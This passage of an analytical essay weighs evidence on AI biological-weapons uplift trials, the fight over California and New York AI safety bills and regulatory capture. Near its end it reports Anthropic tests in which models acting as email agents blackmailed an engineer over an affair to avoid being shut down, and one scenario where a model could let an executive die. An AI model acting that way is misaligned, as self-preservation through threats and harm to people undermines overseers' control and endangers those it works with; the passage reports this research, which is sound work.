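Two studies published in January 2024 included that comparison. In the first, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers each planned an attack in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Team members could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biology and for practicality, and RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product. A plan with good logistics but very weak biology therefore scored badly. For example, one team got 4.50 for practicality and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37.

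Plans written with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and those written without one scored 3.52. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.64), and none of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 were not capable of planning such an attack. This was evidence against what Alstott had told the Senate four months earlier, and an organisation trying to spread fear would be very unlikely to have published it.

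But 12 teams are very few. The reported figures imply a 95% interval from a little over one point worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. The teams' skill mattered more than their tools. One of the two chatbots also refused many questions, so the study partly measured how well that chatbot's safeguards worked. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND's announcement that chatbots do not increase the risk of an attack might be an overstatement, because the teams had only written plans.

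OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists with access had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of making a biological weapon, and outside experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

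OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said that it was not statistically significant. The researchers compared five measures on five tasks for two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of these would look significant by luck alone, so they applied a correction that makes the threshold much stricter. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if they had looked only at total accuracy.

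Neither choice is plainly wrong, because statistical convention guards mainly against false alarms, whereas OpenAI wanted an early warning, for which missing a real danger is the worse mistake. The researchers were also surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Since biological attacks are nonetheless rare, they suspected that a lack of laboratory access and skill held people back more than a lack of information. Mouton and colleagues had found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Most killed nobody, though a record of small, failed attacks can't show how likely a very large one is.

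### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards before anyone had settled whether their models could help novices make biological weapons. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a level of its safety framework meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training obtain weapons capable of mass death. The company said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but that it could no longer rule it out. It added classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, and strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights. In July, OpenAI put similar protections on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It also said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

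Written tests gave both companies a reason for caution. The research report *Bioweapons* notes that OpenAI's o3 model ranked at the 94th percentile among expert virologists. Once a model passes nearly every exam in a field, exams can't show that it is safe. The remaining argument for safety was that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that existing assessments were wrong to assume this.

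These safeguards are modest evidence of sincerity. Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes annoy legitimate biologists, but both companies kept selling the models. Emily Bender's point that a warning can double as an advertisement also applies when a company announces that its new model may be powerful enough to need special protection. However, Anthropic had already committed to these measures in its framework, which would be useless as a precaution if the company followed it only when it had proof of danger.

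### 153 novices in a laboratory

Five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, a research group called Active Site began a direct test in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models had no safety classifiers, so participants could use Opus 4 without the protection Anthropic had just added.

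Over eight weeks the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, without a teacher or written instructions, on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its known genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. The main question, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

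Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five with only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had expected far more of both groups, and so had the biologists and experienced forecasters who made predictions for a companion study. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| People completing the central tasks | Internet only (76) | Internet and models (77) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 14 | 31 |
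| Surveyed experts and forecasters | 9 | 21 |
| Actual result | 5 | 4 |

The experts thus overestimated both how many beginners would succeed and how much the models would help them.

Too few people succeeded to conclude that the models made no difference. Two more successes among the people with models would have put that group ahead, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size. If each of 77 people had a 6% chance of success, five successes would be typical, but three or seven would not be unusual. The 95% interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate, that range is equivalent to between about one and 13 successes among the 77 people with models.

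Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a legislator had thought it equally likely that models doubled the odds and that they had no effect. A trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if there was no effect:

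P(doubled | nothing significant) = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40%

Her estimate falls only from 50% to 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 85%. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but a small hindrance or a more than twofold benefit is still possible.

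Other results also suggest that models helped somewhat. Of the people with models, 53 grew cells successfully, compared with 42 of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded a statistically significant six days or so sooner on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. People with models often got further before they failed, which could matter to someone who had more than eight weeks.

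The models were least useful for the task of choosing and combining pieces of DNA, because they often gave wrong answers that a beginner couldn't recognise as wrong. People who used them more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

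*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on biology questions answered at a computer. The choice of test matters so much that a developer or campaigner could give very different impressions by accurately reporting only this result or only the laboratory result.

Participants in the trial didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy materials or combine the tasks into one project, which made it easier in some ways than a real attack. But a determined group could include a trained biologist and work for years, so the trial was also harder in other ways. The models it used dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

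The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, partly funded the study. It had a representative on the board that authorised publication, and company employees helped with the design. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, judged samples blind and published their code, which left little room for a funder to influence the result. It is also hard to say which result the companies wanted, since an alarming one would have supported their warnings and a reassuring one would have made their products easier to sell.

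### What Anthropic says about its 2026 models

Anthropic's more recent claims mostly concern users who already have expertise or resources. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes trials with biologists who had PhDs. Those with access to the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but the graders did not consider any of their plans fully workable. In June the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went further, stating that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

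These results don't contradict the laboratory trial. Anthropic graded written work by experts using newer models, whereas Hong and colleagues checked what beginners using older models made in the laboratory. Experts can notice a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. No published trial has yet given experienced biologists a model to use in a laboratory.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. Many mass murderers have no special training or resources, so a model that enabled them to carry out a biological attack would greatly increase the number of potential attackers. Helping trained teams would affect far fewer people, but those people are already much closer to succeeding. Amodei's 2023 forecast was mainly about untrained attackers, and the period it covered ended in July 2026. By then Anthropic was claiming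 that models could significantly help well-resourced groups, but nobody had shown that a beginner could use one to make a biological weapon.

Outsiders have checked these statements to very different degrees. No outsider has been able to verify the 2023 study behind Amodei's testimony, because Anthropic never published the details. RAND's researchers didn't work for a developer, but they withheld the names of the chatbots, so nobody can repeat their study exactly. OpenAI had outside biologists write and mark its questions. The UK's AISI has reported that models design some laboratory procedures well and can rival people with PhDs at solving problems in experiments, which supports the companies' general claim that their models know a great deal of biology. The claim about well-resourced attackers rests mainly on Anthropic's own trials and judgement, and so does the reassurance about novel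 weapons. (Outside review of such reports was only beginning in late 2026.)

### How much evidence a precaution needs

Critics can fairly say that governments and companies acted ahead of the evidence, which in 2023 consisted of a secret study, a one-hour classroom exercise and a forecast. The 2024 comparisons found little, and the best trial so far, published in 2026, suggests that the fear about beginners was exaggerated for the models of its time. But waiting for proof is also risky, because the clearest proof would be an attack.

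Whether acting early was reasonable depends on what the action costs. A precaution is worth taking if the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack, multiplied by the harm and by the share of attacks the precaution prevents, exceeds its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would do $100 billion of harm, that classifiers cost $50 million a year and that they stop half of the attacks:

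break-even chance = $50 million / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.1% a year

If a ban on new models cost $20 billion a year and stopped the same share of attacks, it would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of an attack were at least 40%. No trial so far can rule out a risk of one in a thousand, and none supports a risk near 40%, so these numbers justify the classifiers but not the ban. If an attack did $10 trillion of harm, both thresholds would fall a hundredfold, and the ban would need a chance of only 0.4%. The argument depends heavily on how bad the worst attack could be, which uplift trials don't measure.

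The calculation also leaves out who bears the burden of safeguards. When Anthropic and OpenAI filter their own products, most of it falls on them. A law that required reliable safeguards against biological misuse would, like the licences Altman proposed, fall hardest on developers who publish their models' weights. It would favour companies that keep their weights private, and 1a3orn feared in 2023 that research like the MIT exercise would lead to such a law. Legislators who want to restrict open models on these grounds need stronger evidence than a company needs to filter its own chatbot. The most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models and some experienced biologists. As of October 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial of beginners using a 2026 model.

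## 2024 to 2025: who sought binding rules and who fought them

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to make AI developers take precautions by law. Until then, developers that said they wanted regulation had mostly discussed licences nobody had drafted or signed promises nobody enforced. Their response to a specific bill with legal duties is better evidence of what they wanted.

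### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the compute threshold in Biden's executive order. It also covered versions of these models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; crimes on that scale that a model committed by itself; and anything comparably severe.

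Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and file a statement of compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported safety problems and required the state to build a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Companies that did not comply would have risked lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

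These duties went well beyond Biden's order, which only required developers to report the tests they ran. But the bill was weaker than what Altman had suggested to the Senate in May 2023, because it did not require a licence. Developers would have assessed their own models and released them without needing permission.

### Supporters and opponents

The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, sponsored the bill with the youth-led group Encode and Economic Security California. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. In September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Those who still worked at OpenAI or Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, which is better evidence of sincerity than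 an executive's signature on a one-sentence statement.

In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and restated its support for federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would help the United States keep its lead over China, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) also quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

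The warning about departures was weak, because the bill applied to any AI company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. The appeal to Congress was more reasonable, since a company can sincerely fear having to follow fifty different sets of state rules. But Altman had asked senators for federal regulation fifteen months earlier and Congress had passed nothing, so OpenAI gave up very little by preferring a federal law. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) likewise called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. The most important of those efforts was Biden's order, which lasted only another five months.

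Google also objected to the bill. Meta mainly complained that it couldn't shut down other people's copies of its open models and might be liable for what those people did with them. Yann LeCun suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Wiener's amendments partly addressed Meta's objection. In the final version, the shutdown duty covered only models that a company directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The duty of reasonable care still extended to modified versions, so Meta still had reason to worry about liability.

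The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, also opposed the bill. Critics said it would concentrate power in the largest AI companies. Suppose, for illustration, that the audit, paperwork and staff cost $5 million a year. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model would pay 0.5% extra, one that spends $100 million would pay 5%, and one that spends $90 million would pay nothing. The bill would therefore weigh most heavily on the smallest companies it covered, but only on companies with $100 million to spend on a single model. The investors had a better argument in the bill's indirect effect on start-ups, many of which build on models that Meta gives away and might have stopped publishing.

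Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that she rarely gave the California legislature her views but felt obliged to because the bill was moving so quickly. She complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Critics had made much the same complaint a year earlier, when they said that talk of existential risk distracted governments from regulating AI companies, but most of the large companies opposed this bill.

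### How Anthropic changed the bill

Anthropic took longer to decide. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener amended the bill along these lines on August 15. He also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care.

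Amodei then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this. Elon Musk also supported the bill. His company xAI was training models large enough to be covered, so the bill's duties would apply to xAI as well as to its competitors.

Anthropic clearly influenced the text, but that counts as regulatory capture only if the public was worse off as a result. Removing the perjury provision probably did little harm. The limit on penalties before harm occurs is harder to defend, because a company that helped cause a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage, so the threat of a later fine may not deter it enough. But punishing companies before any harm occurs requires officials who can recognise a dangerous model, and few could in 2024.

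The state senate had passed the first version by 32 votes to 1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the senate approved the changes by 30 to 9. Both sides could quote polls. YouGov, working for a group linked to one of the sponsors, told respondents about tests for dangers such as biological weapons and found that 78% of registered voters nationwide supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour after telling people that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although few small start-ups, if any, spend $100 million on training a model.

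### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He noted that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were based in California (Digital Trends) and was concerned that the bill could burden the state's leading AI companies (Michigan Public, 2024).

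If small models may be dangerous too, that is a reason to widen a law rather than to have none. The point about settings is a real disagreement, which IBM had raised with the Senate in 2023, but a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous if its owner sells it for writing emails. Neither objection can have been decisive for Newsom, because a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold.

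The AI Now Institute, which had campaigned for strict European rules and is critical of the large companies, was bitter about the episode. By its account, the industry had persuaded the government to regulate in cooperation with it and with guidance from its experts, and large parts of the industry then fought hard against a bill that required only basic documentation and review for a very narrow class of models.

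### California tries again

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check them, that companies report dangerous incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. It said that evidence of models helping novices with weapons had grown, citing developers' own reports among other things. (The laboratory trial of 153 novices, published the following year, gives that claim less support than the experts might have expected.)

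The report also addressed Newsom's complaint about thresholds. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the report compared rules based on a model's training cost, its performance on tests such as finding software flaws, and its number of commercial users.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic safety information with each release. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law made the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul mandatory, though each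 company still writes its own.

SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. An earlier draft would eventually have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the duties.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, before it passed, and said the bill would write into law practices that leading developers already followed. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models or a testing agreement with the US government. Both OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the bill after Newsom signed it. Meta had refused to sign the European code that summer, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Birhane, Angius and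 colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts diluted the code until its protections for human rights were optional.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it using SB 53 as the model. The new version kept one stricter requirement, that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Andreessen Horowitz and its allies had fought the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final agreement and also called for a federal law.

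| | Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 (signed, 2025) | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as rewritten | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

In both states, the ban was dropped and the fines were reduced before the governor would sign a bill. The large developers found the resulting bills much easier to support.

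In Illinois, OpenAI went further and in spring 2026 backed SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability. Under the bill, a developer that published safety reports would have been liable for a critical harm, such as the deaths of a hundred people, only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Another Illinois bill on frontier models, SB 315, was closer to the California and New York laws.

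SB 3444 comes closest in these years to a rule that plainly favours developers over the public. Someone harmed by a carelessly released model would have lost the right to compensation, and in return the company would have had to publish the kind of documents OpenAI was already publishing. If catastrophic risk is as serious as OpenAI has said, protection from such claims would also be worth a great deal to the company.

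### Washington changes course

At the federal level, the capture argument became a reason to have no safety rules. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. When a massive incumbent seeks safety regulation, he said, people should ask "whether it's for the benefit of the incumbent" or of the public. In June, the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

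Vance's question is sensible, and Stigler would have asked it too. But by February 2025 the largest incumbents had helped defeat the country's best-known safety bill, so Vance's description fitted Altman's 2023 testimony better than recent events. The same suspicion could apply to requests for less regulation. A month after the speech, OpenAI asked the White House for preemption, under which federal law would override state AI laws, and offered voluntary cooperation with the government in exchange.

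In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep this moratorium. In the New York Times, Amodei criticized it as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Some campaigners opposed the moratorium but thought weak rules were hardly better. An article in Tech Policy Press called for outright bans on the worst abuses, tests before release and strong antitrust enforcement, under a plan led by the public rather than the companies. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

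In December 2025 Trump tried a different approach, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state regulation, but that overstates it because a president can't repeal a state's law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### Sacks and Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building.

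Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

The first point is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 hurts start-ups. The second is weaker, because some start-ups buy access to Claude but others train models that compete with it. As for who was responsible for the bills, Wiener introduced SB 1047 with the backing of three advocacy groups, and Anthropic's contribution was to have it softened. Sacks had a better case on SB 53, which Anthropic did help to pass. A law that makes competitors publish the kind of safety framework Anthropic invented burdens Anthropic little and supports its reputation as the careful developer. But it is hard to call the law a barrier to start-ups,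 since it applies to almost none of them.

### Lobbying and election money

Federal filings show how quickly the developers built up their presence in Washington:

| Spending on federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | about $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | about $3.1 million |
| Meta (all subjects) | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | about $26.3 million |

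These figures should be read with caution, because much of Meta's money went to other matters, such as social media, and the filings list the subjects a company lobbied on without always stating which side it took. Anthropic and OpenAI spent about the same amount in 2025, though they disagreed about whether states should make their own rules. Industry as a whole still dominated lobbying on AI. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

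Much larger sums went into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. It favours a single light national standard over state laws, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up separate committees, to which it had committed about $65 million by February 2026, though Birhane and colleagues list Mark Zuckerberg among the founders of Leading the Future.

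Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Some of its advertisements attacked his former job at the software company Palantir, which works for the immigration authorities, instead of his views on AI. The group presumably didn't expect voters to turn against a candidate for wanting AI safety rules.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then the two networks opposed to strict state rules had together announced about $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's donation. The comparison is rough because it mixes money raised with money promised and leaves out Public First Action's other donors. It also leaves out Musk, who had endorsed SB 1047 and then, according to Birhane and colleagues,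 gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump, who revoked Biden's order.

If developers and their investors wanted strict safety rules to keep out competitors, most of this money went to the wrong side.

### What researchers of capture found

Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy which outcomes the industry was seeking. Most feared it would get weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it. One said the idea of building regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

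The experts mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other method of influence. They described executives warning that regulation would let China win, presenting safety and innovation as opposites, or offering their own voluntary policies as the natural starting point for a law. One former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, where officials can't match their knowledge. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews and influence over universities in 10. The paper notes that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

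Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found some of the experts through referrals and interviewed no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They also showed each person a list of possible methods, which may have prompted some answers. The lead researcher held a fellowship at RAND, whose influence on Biden's order had just become controversial. But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 had begun in earnest, so the experts' main fear can be treated as a prediction, and it came true for most of the large companies.

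Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in news reports. They listed 27 methods in five categories, from lobbying and private meetings to breaking existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments defending the companies' actions. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and arguments about competitiveness in 12. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, were also among the most frequent.

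Warnings of extinction are not among the recurring arguments in that list. This counts against the idea that companies influence regulation mostly by frightening officials, especially as one of the periods studied included the Bletchley summit, when officials would have been easiest to frighten. The evidence is only moderate because researchers who think of capture mainly as the weakening of rules are more likely to notice arguments for weaker rules. Their list of methods also includes "hyping technologies" and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety while doing little about it, so they may have counted some warnings under those headings.

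The counts could easily change with different readers or a different sample of articles. Two people read each article separately, and at first they agreed exactly on the methods in only 21 of the 100. In 35 articles, they identified none of the same methods. They settled their differences by discussion, which removes simple mistakes but can also lead both readers to the same bias. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection that the researchers had built around capture, but in only 3% of the other 75, which all came from Reuters.

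The Reuters articles date from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. None includes the last months of SB 1047, the passage of SB 53 or the moratorium, so the study lacks the best American evidence on its subject. Birhane and colleagues also count a method of influence as capture without showing that it changed a rule, and they say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their data do not support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

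Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, come closest to the industry-narrative claim because they argue that developers use safety work itself to avoid regulation. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support their voluntary frameworks, but they also call the science of evaluation "nascent", which becomes a reason to fund more research and postpone binding law. That research then makes the frameworks look more rigorous, which helps justify further delay.

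Yew and Judge support this with the companies' own words. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science was at an early stage and that officials should help it mature. In Anthropic's response to SB 1047, Amodei used the same idea as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". When Anthropic introduced its safety framework in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products. Yew and Judge add that governments' safety institutes can end up reassuring the public about a private system, since the British one often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. They compare the institutes to the credit-rating agencies that depended on fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

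They also list requests for exemptions. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and got much of what it wanted. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. But lobbyists make this kind of request by appealing to innovation, and they don't need to warn about catastrophe to do so.

Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are useless, and they interpret selected statements, which can't establish motive. The science of evaluation was young. In 2024, researchers still could not agree on whether a chatbot helped with biological weapons, and a law that prescribed particular tests would soon have been out of date. Anthropic also made its remark about a bill it then judged worth having on balance. The argument describes OpenAI better, because OpenAI praised evaluation but opposed a bill that would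 have required safety testing and outside audits.

### Which version of the charge survives

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed rules milder than the licences Altman had proposed in 2023. None of the laws that followed requires a licence or applies its main duties to small companies. Altman's proposal is still the best evidence that developers wanted strict rules as a barrier to entry, but in its simplest form that claim is wrong about most of the industry, at least for these years.

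Opposition to SB 1047 fits much better with another version of the industry-narrative claim, that companies warn in public but resist rules that would bind them now. OpenAI matches this version most closely. Meta doesn't, because its leaders had mostly dismissed the warnings, and neither does Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic is a mixed case, since it weakened one bill before cautiously supporting it, endorsed a lighter one, and spent money and lost political goodwill opposing the moratorium. If it had only wanted to look responsible, it could have stayed out of the fight with the White House.

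Support for light rules is harder to interpret than opposition to strict ones. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies like to have their existing practices written into law, because they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits that description, but a company that sincerely wanted regulation might also have supported it if it couldn't get a stronger law. The proposals developers made in late 2026, after real incidents, are a further test of which motive was behind their support.

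Some writers conclude that any powerful regulator would be dangerous, whatever AI companies want today. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from technology may expose the public to regulatory capture instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI developers would press a central regulator for favours, and so would universities, lawyers, hospitals and media companies, which all have reasons to want AI held back. This is a fair argument against the Frontier Model Division, but a weaker one against a duty to publish a safety framework, because officials would have few favours to grant.

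The remaining charge, that the industry used its influence to get weak laws, is much better supported than the charge that it sought strict ones. But it is awkward for critics who consider the catastrophes imaginary, because SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were written to prevent them.

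## 2025 to June 2026: testing the claims about deception and hacking

The biology trials measured what people could do with a model's help. From 2025 developers also published findings about what models do when they work largely on their own, as agents that read email, write code and operate a computer for hours. Some of these findings concerned hacking, and others concerned deception, which matters for loss of control because operators can't correct a system that misleads them. Several of the most alarming reports came from Anthropic, and outsiders had to judge how far to believe them.

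### An agent that finds a secret

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if the engineer replaced it. A month later, the company published results from similar tests on its competitors' models.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, each model acted as an email agent with access to sensitive company data and without human oversight of its messages. In one scenario, the model received information that a manager who was about to shut it down was having an extramarital affair. The researchers had not told it to do anything malicious. In a text-only version of the test, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail about 96% of the time. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In another scenario,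 which Fortune called deliberately extreme, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

The comparison helped Anthropic by showing that Claude was not the only model to behave this way. But a company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to announce that its newest product had blackmailed someone in nearly every run.

A rate of 96% sounds like a forecast, but it describes one invented situation. The number of real cases would depend on how often that situation arises:

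cases a year = tasks a year × share of tasks that resemble the test × rate in the test

Suppose that agents carry out a billion office tasks a year. A 96% rate would produce about ten blackmail attempts a year if one task in 100 million put a model in such a position, and about 9,600 if one in 100,000 did. The experiment measured only the 96% rate, which applies to real offices only if models behave there as they did in the invented one.

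### Lessons from a chimpanzee

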